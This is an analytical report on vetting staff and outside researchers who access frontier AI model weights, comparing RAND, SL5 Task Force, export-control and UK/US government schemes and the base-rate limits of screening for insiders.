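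RAND would also have the company vet its investors, in case one presses it to weaken security. This vetting covers conflicting interests and foreign control, so it has little in common with SC or DV.

At SL4, RAND's scheme bars third parties from the weights and from the protected systems that hold them, even if they have passed vetting. A developer would have to refuse an outside researcher who held the highest clearance in Britain. The scheme uses vetting to make the developer's own employees safer to trust.

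At SL5, RAND calls for any system that contains the weights to have protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material. By this it mainly means the rules for secure buildings, and it does not require the government to accredit the company. It also calls for bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material. Vetting can identify an engineer who is vulnerable to threats, while this protection makes threats less likely to succeed.

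RAND based its levels largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them were senior staff at leading AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. They argued most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would damage productivity and company culture. All of RAND's proposals for checking people are at SL3 or above, where the experts agreed less. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail.

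### The SenL scheme

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5, RAND's highest security level, into a standard. It published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, hosts the group. Its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice at leading AI companies as short of SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme with the same goal and names personnel security as one of its five main needs.

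The standard's personnel scheme has five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. SenL-5, which describes a job, is easily confused with SL5, which describes a company's defences. A company at SL5 would have people at all five Sensitivity Levels.

The company gives each position a level based on what its holder can access, including both the protected models and the infrastructure that secures them. It reviews the level every year and whenever the duties change. The procedure comes from American position designation, in which an official at the hiring agency has to estimate how much damage misconduct could do. A company using SenL avoids that estimate, the hardest judgement in the American system, by looking at the holder's access instead. However, two people with equal access to very different models could end up at the same level unless the company first decides which models need protection.

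SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights, whose work the company divides into closed compartments. A separate framework document, dated November 2025, holds the detailed definitions. The duties that employees accept show how the levels build up:

| Level | Duties in the access agreement | Interviews | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality; acceptance of monitoring | None required | Every 18 months |
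| SenL-2 | The same | None required | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | None required | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-4 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance that some actions need two people | Applicant and referees | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-5 | Adds special rules for custodians and limits on work after leaving | Applicant and referees | Every 13 months |

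Everyone at SenL-1 or above completes a "private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one used for American national security posts. The company checks the answers against whatever sources a private employer may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5 it also interviews the applicant and the referees about the applicant's character and reliability.

Monitoring also increases with the level. At the lowest level, the company periodically repeats criminal record checks and audits people's accounts. At the highest, it closely watches everything a custodian does with the compartmented systems. A warning sign at any level can lead to early rescreening or suspension of access.

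The rescreening interval changes little between the lowest and highest levels. In the seven years before a British DV holder's first review, a SenL-5 custodian would be rescreened six times and a SenL-1 office worker four times. Most rescreening would therefore be of the people with the least access. For example, a developer with 1,800 staff at SenL-1 and 20 at SenL-5 would rescreen 1,200 office workers and about 18 custodians a year.

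The US government, by contrast, has replaced scheduled reinvestigations with continuous automated checks. A private company cannot simply join that system, which may be a reason to keep scheduled reinvestigations. That reason is weaker at SenL-1, where a missed problem would do less harm.

New staff may start work before their vetting is complete, but only if the company has other safeguards in place until then. This condition addresses a weakness in the American practice of letting people begin after the first record checks. How well it works depends on the safeguards, and any that are strong enough to stop an unvetted engineer from taking the model would probably stop most vetted engineers too.

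The time vetting takes is also a problem. The SL5 Task Force wants a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. If private vetting took as long as American high-risk vetting did in early 2026, it would take nearly five of those months. A developer would have to start vetting its likely custodians before it knew whether it needed SL5.

### Who would need the highest level

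The SenL scheme has five levels, but the standard's rules for buildings could mean that many researchers need the fifth. According to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, the protected network supports model development, training and internal use. People may use that network only inside a "red zone", a hardened area modelled on the rooms where governments keep intelligence material. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a red zone unescorted.

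A researcher at SenL-4 would have passed the interviews and accepted the travel rules, but would still need a SenL-5 colleague beside her whenever she worked on the network. A developer with 300 such researchers could move most of them up to SenL-5, which would make it harder to keep custodians a small group, or it could use its custodians as escorts, which would take up the time of the people it trusts most. Either way, the middle levels would separate people less than the table suggests.

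Staff of outside suppliers also receive SenL levels if they help to build critical components. A developer could extend this to academics, and Hallam might then hold SenL-3 for a year while she studied activations. But the Task Force has not settled how to apply an equal standard of screening to people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad, and this affects Hallam directly. It has also not settled how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and this affects many of the engineers she would work with.

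The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* requires a company to vet anyone with unescorted access to the systems holding the weights "in proportion to that access". The June revision made SenL one of two ways to do this, the other being a formal partnership with the government. The Task Force considers the partnership stronger, though a partnership may need new legal authority. It describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research.

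The revised screening rule no longer mentions the private SF-86 or interviews, but the June overview still lists interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5, so the details may simply have moved to the framework document. The overview also calls SenL "the strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearance programmes. That is the designers' own view of a scheme still at version 0.1, and the offer of a government path suggests that they do not think the approximation is close enough for every purpose.

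### A shorter ladder based on export controls

Khawam and Schnabel would ask far less of most employees. Their proposal starts from American export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in the United States. Defence contractors and chip makers have worked under this rule for decades. They comply through technology control plans, which set out who may use which technology and on what conditions, and include staff screening.

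The first of the three steps covers most staff. The developer checks each person's status under export law and whether their name is on a government list of restricted parties. This step does not require an interview, a credit check or a long questionnaire.

The second step applies to people who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous abilities related to cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer reviews their "substantive contacts", a term from American arms export rules, looking for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there. Khawam and Schnabel base this step on a provision under which nationality alone does not rule a person out.

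The third step covers the few people who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards. For those in the most sensitive posts, the developer would use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and would judge the results by the SEAD 4 guidelines for US security clearances. Foreign influence, foreign preference and financial weakness would count most.

This ladder is better than access depth alone at placing people who can only type questions. A tester who sends text to the developer's strongest unreleased model has very shallow access, but the second step covers her because of the model she is using. Someone who downloads the weights of a small public model would not need the third step, because anyone can already download them. Khawam and Schnabel write about employees, however, so a developer would have to decide whether the same steps suit visiting academics and outside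 evaluators.

The top step of the ladder requires continuous vetting for anyone who can "disable a model's safeguards". Read literally, that would include every user of hosted fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The phrase makes more sense if it covers only people who can switch off safeguards on a model that others use, or on one that is dangerous without them. A developer that adopted the ladder would need to state this limit explicitly.

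Like Britain's Counter Terrorist Check, the middle step covers one kind of risk well but does not normally include finances. Suppose an engineer born in Ohio owes $60,000 and has never left the country. A review of foreign contacts would find nothing, but a foreign intelligence officer might exploit the debt. Adding a credit check at this step would cost little and close much of this gap.

Khawam and Schnabel also try to avoid the mistake of treating every foreign employee as a danger. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Among researchers who published at the leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China. A developer that stopped hiring such people would lose many of its best candidates, some of them to Chinese competitors.

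Vetting cannot remove every legal barrier, though. Some work requires an export licence for each foreign employee, and the developer must keep the person away from that work while the application is pending. Citizens of partner countries can use certain exceptions, but citizens of China have no comparable one. For technology under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A Chinese researcher could therefore pass the most thorough vetting and still be unable to take part. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping such people out of weapons-related tests while letting them use the models for other work.

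State law also complicates vetting. A Californian employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they do not want a suspected agent to read their assessment. Khawam and Schnabel favour a narrow federal exemption for sensitive AI posts, or government help that keeps the secret part of the file out of the company's hands. An exemption would disadvantage applicants, because Khawam and Schnabel propose no appeal procedure and a copy of the report may be the only way for a rejected engineer to discover that the investigators had confused her with someone else.

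### The proposals beside the government ladders

The table compares the lightest and deepest check under each approach. RAND's entry is for SL3, the first level at which it requires checks.

| Approach | Ordinary staff | Deepest access | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | BPSS: identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | DV: records, full financial review, interviews with applicant and referees | None set for BPSS; up to 7 years for DV |
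| US government | Tier 1: SF-85 and record checks | Tier 5: SF-86, record checks, interviews | Continuous vetting, not yet at Tier 1 |
| RAND | Background check, contents not specified | "Extensive screening", contents not specified | Every 6 months for sensitive access |
| SenL | Private SF-86 | Private SF-86, interviews with applicant and referees | Every 18 months, falling to 13 |
| Khawam and Schnabel | Export status and restricted-party lists | Questionnaire judged by SEAD 4 | Continuous vetting for the most sensitive posts |

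The approaches are most alike for people with the deepest access. All except RAND's, which doesn't specify what the vetting would contain, would have these people disclose a great deal about their lives and then have someone judge the whole record. The approaches differ much more over ordinary staff.

SenL has the strictest vetting at the lowest level, stricter even than that of the US government, whose form it borrows. The United States gives people in low-risk posts the shorter SF-85, and Britain's BPSS requires only four checks. An accountant at a developer using SenL would therefore disclose more than an accountant in most US or British government departments.

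The threat that SL5 addresses gives some reason to vet staff who don't work with models. A foreign intelligence service with plenty of time could recruit a payroll clerk to learn which engineers are in debt. Staff also change jobs, and a developer that already held someone's vetting form could move them to a more sensitive post sooner.

However, the developer would have to protect intimate files on its whole workforce. The 2015 breaches at OPM showed how attractive such files are, and a spy who stole them could look for employees worth approaching. The scheme is also inconsistent, because the developer collects details of foreign contacts from everyone at SenL-1 but doesn't require people to report new ones until SenL-3. Using a short form at the first two levels and the full one from SenL-3 would match the reporting duties better and leave far fewer sensitive files to steal.

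Khawam and Schnabel's first step may be too light compared with BPSS. Restricted-party lists contain people a government has already identified, and very few job applicants will be on one. BPSS would add a check of employment history and criminal convictions for a modest price. Most employers probably do some of this already, in which case the two differ less in practice than they appear to in the table.

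In all these private schemes, the developer judges its own recruits, the same weakness that the Mandelson case exposed in Britain. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the decision to a security officer whom the hiring team cannot overrule. RAND recommends something similar at SL4, where the security team can refuse to compromise even when the company's leaders want it to.

### What developers check now

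There is little public evidence about developers' own checks, and it is unclear whether any developer publishes a graded scheme that links background checks to model access. Khawam and Schnabel name no developer that does, and take their examples from defence contractors and government vetting.

Two published safety frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie stronger precautions to more capable models. When RAND reviewed such policies in 2024, it found that they treated security as a critical part of the plan but had not yet set out concrete measures. The policies have changed since, so the finding mainly explains why RAND wrote its levels. Another RAND report, on how governments might promote better security at AI developers, notes that some companies have made voluntary commitments but their approaches are inconsistent. It also warns that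 very strict requirements could shut out small firms, which would find it costly to rescreen everyone every 18 months.

OpenAI already has staff who specialise in vetting, but their job is to help employees get cleared for classified government programmes. Its advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a post handling employees' clearances, briefings and government approvals. American agencies may request clearances only for people who need access to classified information, so an engineer who looks after OpenAI's most valuable weights would not qualify on that ground alone. OpenAI's experience with the forms and procedures could still help if it wanted to build a private vetting scheme.

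On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Khawam and Schnabel, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, users the order did not target also lost access for more than two weeks.

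Nationality is a simpler fact than a person's debts or foreign contacts, but developers rarely need it to sell ordinary access, and collecting it from every customer would be intrusive. They have a better reason to ask when they offer a cybersecurity firm or a biology laboratory a model with fewer restrictions. Even then, confirming that a customer works for a real laboratory completes only the identity check, the first of the four steps, and provides little evidence of whether the customer would misuse the model.

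Developers still decide case by case whether to give outside researchers access, as RUSI found. If Hallam applied to three developers for the same activations, she might have to prove her identity to one, sign a contract with another and answer questions about her foreign travel for the third. She would have no transferable clearance, and the other two developers would learn nothing from a refusal by the first.

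## Checks that only a government can run

A developer vetting Ruth Hallam could do much of what a government vetting officer does, such as inspecting her passport, calling her former employers and interviewing her for three hours. But it could not search MI5's files or find out automatically if the police arrested her.

### Who can obtain each check

| Check | Private employer or university, UK | Private employer or university, US | What the government can add |
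|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Passport and border records |
| Employment history | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Criminal record | Unspent convictions | Court records, with time limits in some states | Spent convictions (UK); FBI fingerprint records (US) |
| Credit history | Usually only court judgments and insolvencies | Yes, with written permission | Fuller credit file (UK); banks' reports of suspicious activity (US) |
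| Interviews | Yes | Yes | Criminal penalties for lying (US) |
| Security service records | No | No | Files on the applicant and known associates |
| Other intelligence | No | No | Reports from agents and allied services |
| Continuous police alerts | No | Commercial searches of court records | FBI's Rap Back (US) |

Employers in both countries must already confirm that new staff have the right to work there, so they have some practice in checking identity, but impostors still apply. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

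Criminal records are harder to get. A British employer can see spent convictions only for jobs that the law lists, such as work with children, and AI research is not on the list. An employer also commits an offence if it makes an applicant request their own police file and hand it over. American employers usually pay a screening firm to search court records. In California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, these firms generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. Private employers can check the FBI's fingerprint records only where a law allows it. Congress has allowed these checks for people with unescorted access to nuclear power stations, and could do the same for people with access to model weights.

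An AI developer can interview applicants too, but the government has more power over the people it questions. Making a false statement on the SF-86, the US questionnaire for national security posts, is a federal crime, while an applicant who makes one on a developer's own copy of the form may lose only the job. Some US agencies also use polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring.

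The sources that American law requires agencies to combine for continuous vetting, as summarised by PolicyRisk, show roughly what a company would miss. A developer can search or buy much of the public, commercial, credit and social media information. It cannot search the government's own files or most watchlists, although governments publish their lists of sanctioned people.

How easily a company can copy a check depends little on the check's vetting level. Any employer with trained staff can conduct the interviews that make Developed Vetting so expensive. The Counter Terrorist Check is a much lower level and costs far less, but it adds spent convictions and MI5 records, which a company cannot get for an AI engineer. A developer could therefore spend thousands of pounds vetting each person and still miss something that a quick government search would find.

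### Why individuals cannot apply for a clearance

Hallam cannot avoid this by getting a government clearance herself and showing it to each developer, because in Britain only a sponsor can open an application. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) explains in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability, so a department or government-sponsored contractor must keep it under review. If Hallam had no sponsor, nobody would be responsible for noticing changes in her circumstances.

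The United States has a similar rule. According to RAND, applicants must need classified information for their official duties, and a government agency must sponsor them. An independent researcher with no government contract has no such duties, so she does not qualify, even if she is trustworthy and a developer would pay for the investigation.

She could get a sponsor by taking on government work. If the UK's AI Security Institute hired her as a contractor for a project that required clearance, it could sponsor her until the project ended. Under Memorandum 11, a presidential order from June 2026, US agencies must start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Members of the reserve might gain the official duties that sponsorship requires.

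Relying on government clearances may make researchers less independent. RUSI observes that outside evaluators have already begun to move closer to national security bodies to develop their methods alongside government institutes. If those bodies also controlled the clearances, an evaluator who criticised a government's handling of AI might worry about losing access to the models.

### Short residence and foreign citizenship

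Vetting officers mostly search records in their own country. British departments normally look for three years' residence in the UK for a Counter Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. If an applicant moved from Brazil two years ago, a British credit agency has two years of data on her, and MI5 may have no records on her. UKSV could ask for references from Brazil, but they would be harder to verify than references from Leeds.

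Deeper vetting levels require more of an applicant's history because they are meant to rule out more risks. A check for unspent convictions can draw on a certificate from another country's police. An officer assessing whether an applicant could be blackmailed wants to know about old debts, relationships and employers, and to speak to people who remember them. In some countries the officer cannot safely ask, because the local intelligence service would learn from the inquiry that the applicant was about to start sensitive work.

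Britain does not require citizenship for every clearance, though it reserves some posts for British nationals. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Executive Order 12968 lets agencies give limited access to foreigners with special expertise, but only if the access is for specific work, the US could release the material to their country, and an agency can properly investigate the previous ten years of their lives.

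These rules fit AI research badly. Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Some have since become American citizens, so the citizenship requirement would not exclude all of them. Even so, a developer that required US clearances for everyone who works with its weights would probably have to take many of its best people off that work.

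A private scheme can drop the citizenship rule, but the records would still be missing. The developer would have to decide whether to accept a shorter history, spend more on inquiries abroad or supervise the person more closely for the first few years.

### Memorandum 11 and the June directive

In June 2026 the US government took two very different approaches to this problem within about a week. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly concerns military and intelligence use of AI, but it also gives the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and running joint security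 tests.

The memorandum does not define the vetting help it offers, and its use of "may" means that officials could have met the early October deadline without checking any engineers. It also does not give companies a right to help or agencies new legal powers, so an agency would need existing authority to search its files for a developer.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. RUSI quotes the department's letter as ordering Anthropic to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Khawam and Schnabel instead describe the order as a licence requirement for the same group, which would allow individuals to be approved. Under the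 usual export rules, an employer applies separately for each foreign employee and includes a CV, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass the technology on.

That route to access made little difference while Anthropic kept both models closed to everyone. After two weeks of negotiation, a settlement ended the controls on 30 June, but it covered only those two models. According to Khawam and Schnabel, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of all American AI developers from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from an executive order that month after the industry objected.

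### Barring by nationality or vetting individuals

A bar by nationality has some practical advantages. A developer that knows its employees' citizenship can apply the bar in a day, whereas high-risk investigations in the US averaged 82 days in the spring of 2026. The developer doesn't need to collect anybody's bank statements or question their friends. The bar also addresses a danger that a background check can miss, since a foreign government may threaten the parents of an employee who has never done anything wrong.

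However, citizenship is a poor guide to that danger. A naturalised American may also have parents in the country concerned, while a Canadian engineer may have no tie to any hostile state. The citizenship bar would exclude the Canadian but admit an American engineer who was selling secrets to pay off a debt. Khawam and Schnabel would judge each person by their contacts and conduct.

The bar also affects people outside the United States. RUSI warns that the June directive showed allied countries how quickly they could lose access to an American model and gave them another reason to build their own. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. If such plans succeed, American officials will have less influence over who can use the most capable models.

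Khawam and Schnabel base their review of foreign contacts on an American arms export rule. That rule also lets certain organisations rely instead on a clearance that the employee holds from the host government. This option would help an American developer that can't find enough records on a researcher who has lived in another country for twenty years, because that country's government can search far more of them.

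Individual vetting is weakest for the people the bar would exclude, since they often have the fewest records in the country checking them. It also takes time, so a bar may be defensible for a few weeks in an emergency, while a developer finds out who has access and checks them. A permanent bar is much harder to defend, because the developer eventually has time to learn something about each person.

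### Clearances for cryptography

By December 2026, the NSA was considering requiring US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It might also ask to see any important findings first. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, attributed these plans to two people familiar with them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Days earlier, the NSA and American technology companies had announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had thought.

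Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. The government often requires company staff who do sensitive work for it to hold clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. An AI company's mathematician with no government contract would also need an agency to sponsor the clearance, and the Reuters report does not mention one.

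Because US clearances normally require citizenship, the rule would effectively bar many researchers because of their nationality, even though each applicant would undergo an individual investigation. Companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

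OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions about code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics. His objection is strong for ideas that others can rediscover, but weaker for model weights, which a rival cannot reproduce without enormous computing power.

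In response to the reports, the NSA told Axios on 8 December that it was not slowing technology down and was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA did not mention vetting in the statement, so it is unclear whether the help listed in Memorandum 11 has begun.

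Developers have been hiring people who used to do this work for the government. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. Anthropic also said that it vets its personnel strictly, but did not describe the checks. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people and can probably interview candidates better than most human resources departments, but they cannot bring their old agencies' files with them.

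### Government partnership or private vetting

The SL5 Task Force doubts that a developer using its private SenL levels can vet recruits well enough alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in its March 2026 draft, calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists its adequacy first among the open questions. The Task Force is planning for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. An intelligence service with those resources could supply a recruit with convincing referees and pay off the recruit's debts before a credit check. The developer might then find nothing wrong, even if a government agency already knew who the recruit's handler was.

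Under the SL5 Task Force's other route, a formal partnership, the government would investigate the staff, decide whether to trust them and apply its own reinvestigation rules. A developer can use SenL without government permission, but the Task Force says that SenL too would benefit greatly from information the government could share.

The March draft suggests three ways to involve the government. A classified contract would give some employees the official need that a clearance requires, but not colleagues who work only on commercial models. An information-sharing arrangement could cover more people, because the developer would do the vetting and the government would only check names against its files. New legislation could open particular records to AI developers, as Congress did for nuclear power stations, but would take longest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank,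 also wants the government to help the operators and users of advanced AI data centres with personnel screening.

If the government kept the secret part of the file, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, it would send the developer only a recommendation on access. The developer could not tell how strong the evidence behind a negative recommendation was. It would need a way to ask for a review, and the employee would need someone independent who could see the file.

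A partnership would also give the government influence over whom a developer can employ. RUSI points out that AI companies negotiate with Washington one by one, and that the government had recently designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials in a similar dispute could slow a company's vetting without refusing anybody. A published deadline and the same criteria for every developer would make this harder.

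Hallam probably could not use the American partnership route, because she works in Britain and has no US agency to sponsor her. An American developer could vet her privately, but would learn less about her than British officials could find out in a few weeks. It might be better for the UK's AI Security Institute to sponsor her and for the developer to accept her British clearance, much as the arms export rules accept a clearance from a host government. She would first need to work with the institute on a project that required clearance.

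## How well vetting identifies people who later misuse access

If the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored Ruth Hallam and British officials cleared her, a developer that accepted the clearance would be relying on a prediction about how she would use its model. The officials would have based that prediction on her past, which they would know a good deal about.

Vetting can reduce misuse in three ways. An organisation can refuse people who show warning signs. People with something to hide may decide not to apply. Once someone has access, checks and watchful colleagues may reveal that the person has changed. Researchers have some figures on warning signs and on later changes, but people who never apply leave almost no record.

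### Why refusals do not prove accuracy

Suppose a developer vets 1,000 applicants, refuses 20 and never detects a theft. Nobody can find out whether any of the 20 would have stolen the weights, because they never had access. The 980 approvals are not much better as evidence, since an undetected thief looks the same as a reliable employee.

To measure the accuracy of vetting properly, an agency would have to give every applicant access, whatever their results, and wait to see who misused it. No agency would try this with real secrets. A more practical study would follow people whom officers approved despite some concern, and compare their later security violations with those of people who raised no concerns. British vetting officers' concern ratings might supply the data, but ministers do not even publish the number of refusals.

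### Ten misusers among 10,000 applicants

When few applicants would misuse their access, even an accurate check can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants would misuse their access, and a check flags 80% of them but also 5% of honest applicants. It would flag 8 of the 10 and about 500 of the 9,990 honest applicants. Only about 1.6% of the people flagged would have misused their access.

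The general formula for that last figure is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of applicants who would misuse access, d is the share of those people whom the check flags, and f is the share of honest people whom it flags. The result depends heavily on b:

| Misusers among 10,000 | Caught, on average | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who would misuse access |
|---|---|---|---|
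| 1 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |

Nobody knows which row of the table fits an AI developer. Researchers for the US Defense Department have identified 209 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. The government employs and clears millions of people, so the rate of spying among them is probably well below one in 1,000, unless a great many spies remain undiscovered. A leading AI developer might have a higher rate, because it is a small organisation that several intelligence services have reason to target.

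If a developer has only 20 people who can copy its weights, and one person in 1,000 would misuse that access, there is a 2% chance that the group includes such a person. The same check would, on average, flag one honest engineer. Because misuse would be so rare in a group this small, the developer could run the check for decades without learning whether it works.

### The polygraph calculation

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. The US Department of Energy was using polygraph tests to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that if an examiner tested a randomly chosen spy and a randomly chosen loyal employee, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten.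 The council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

An examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be before a person fails. The council worked out two settings:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the strict setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

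Passing the test is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Among all employees tested, one in 1,000 is a spy. That rate falls substantially, to about one in 4,200, among those who pass the strict version. Among those who pass the lenient version it falls only to one in 1,245, so a pass gives the laboratory little new information.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Its evidence on accuracy came from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the examiner knows exactly what to ask. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses the machine measures. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen people unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department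 of Energy*.

### What carries over to background checks

The arithmetic applies to any search for rare offenders, including Developed Vetting and the American Tier 5 investigation. The polygraph's error rates do not apply to background checks, which look for facts, such as an undeclared bankruptcy, that an investigator can confirm from other records. The uncertainty lies in predicting future conduct from those facts. The council saw the same difficulty in polygraph tests of job applicants, and asked whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts spying.

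Background checks also allow better follow-up than polygraphs do. Doctors sometimes screen many people with an imperfect test because they can give a more accurate one to those who test positive. The council found no such second test for the polygraph, but a vetting officer who sees a worrying debt can read the court file, question the applicant and speak to referees.

Suppose follow-up clears 450 of the 500 honest applicants in the earlier example and wrongly clears 2 of the 8 misusers. The organisation then refuses 56 people, 6 of whom would have done harm. That is a far better ratio than 8 in 508, but it depends on the two stages making different mistakes. A recruit prepared by an intelligence service may get through both. The council thought combining methods should improve detection, but found no serious studies of it.

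### Warning signs among known spies

The Defense Department founded its Personnel and Security Research Center, PERSEREC, after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. It has since published a series of studies of Americans who betrayed secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers the 209 spies mentioned above, including people who leaked secrets or passed on restricted technology. When they began spying, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

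The 138 cases show that people with clearances can still misuse their access, but not that vetting fails two-thirds of the time. People with clearances have more secrets to sell, so they were likely to make up much of the list. The list also leaves out people who might have joined it if an agency had not refused them a clearance.

Some of the signs that vetting officers look for are more common among spies. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, studied 148 cases up to 1998 and found that 39% of the offenders had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared staff in general. Even so, foreign relatives are a poor basis for refusing anyone. If 10 people in a group of 10,000 were spies, and 20% of the honest people had foreign relatives, a check would flag about 4 spies and almost 2,000 honest people. It would flag far more honest people at an AI developer that recruits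 much of its research staff abroad. Fischer also found that most of the relatives had played no part in the recruitment, and that most came from friendly countries.

Credit checks can miss people who misuse access for money, because many of them have no known financial problems. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission and were convicted by the end of 2017. Money was a motive for 40 of them, but only 21 of the 83 had done anything before their arrest that raised a concern under the government's financial guideline. At least 19 of the 40 therefore showed no known financial warning sign. Jaros and colleagues attribute this to greed rather than need, and a credit check reveals little about someone who can pay their bills but wants more money.

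Criminal conduct appeared in 25 cases, drug concerns in 12 and alcohol concerns in 12. All 83 had broken the guideline on handling protected information, but this is much less useful than it looks because taking the material was itself a breach.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005) quoted another study, in which 30% of the insiders had earlier arrests. The reader asked how many of those arrests had led to convictions. The figure also means little without the arrest rate among comparable employees who did nothing wrong.

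### How many meant harm when they joined

Jaros and colleagues found that only nine of the 83 people in their study had sought a particular job or career in order to take material. They worked from public sources, so they may have missed some hidden intentions, but *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) also describes spies who hide their intention at hiring as rarer than employees who turn to spying later.

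Ana Montes was one of the rarer cases. A friend recruited her for Cuban intelligence while they were graduate students in Washington. In 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba on false passports, and their training there included practice polygraph tests. Montes later became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Herbig writes that she reported to Cuba for 17 years. A deeper check would have had to uncover a trip that a foreign government had worked to hide.

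Edward Buchanan also planned to spy from the start, but was much less skilled. As an Air Force trainee in 1985, he offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets while his Top Secret clearance was still in progress and he did not yet have any secrets to give. Air Force investigators caught him by posing as buyers, but the background check might have cleared him.

For everyone else, what matters is what changed after they joined. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* lists four conditions for espionage: an opportunity, a motive, an ability to overcome moral scruples or fear of being caught, and a trigger, such as a divorce or a lost promotion. A vetting officer can ask about money and judge character, but the trigger often comes years later. Most people who experience such an event also never betray anyone.

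There may also be no foreign contact to find at the outset. According to Heuer, about three-quarters of Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage over two decades had volunteered to spy, or had joined a close American friend who had. Vetting that focuses on approaches by foreign agents would miss the moment when an employee decides to look for a buyer.

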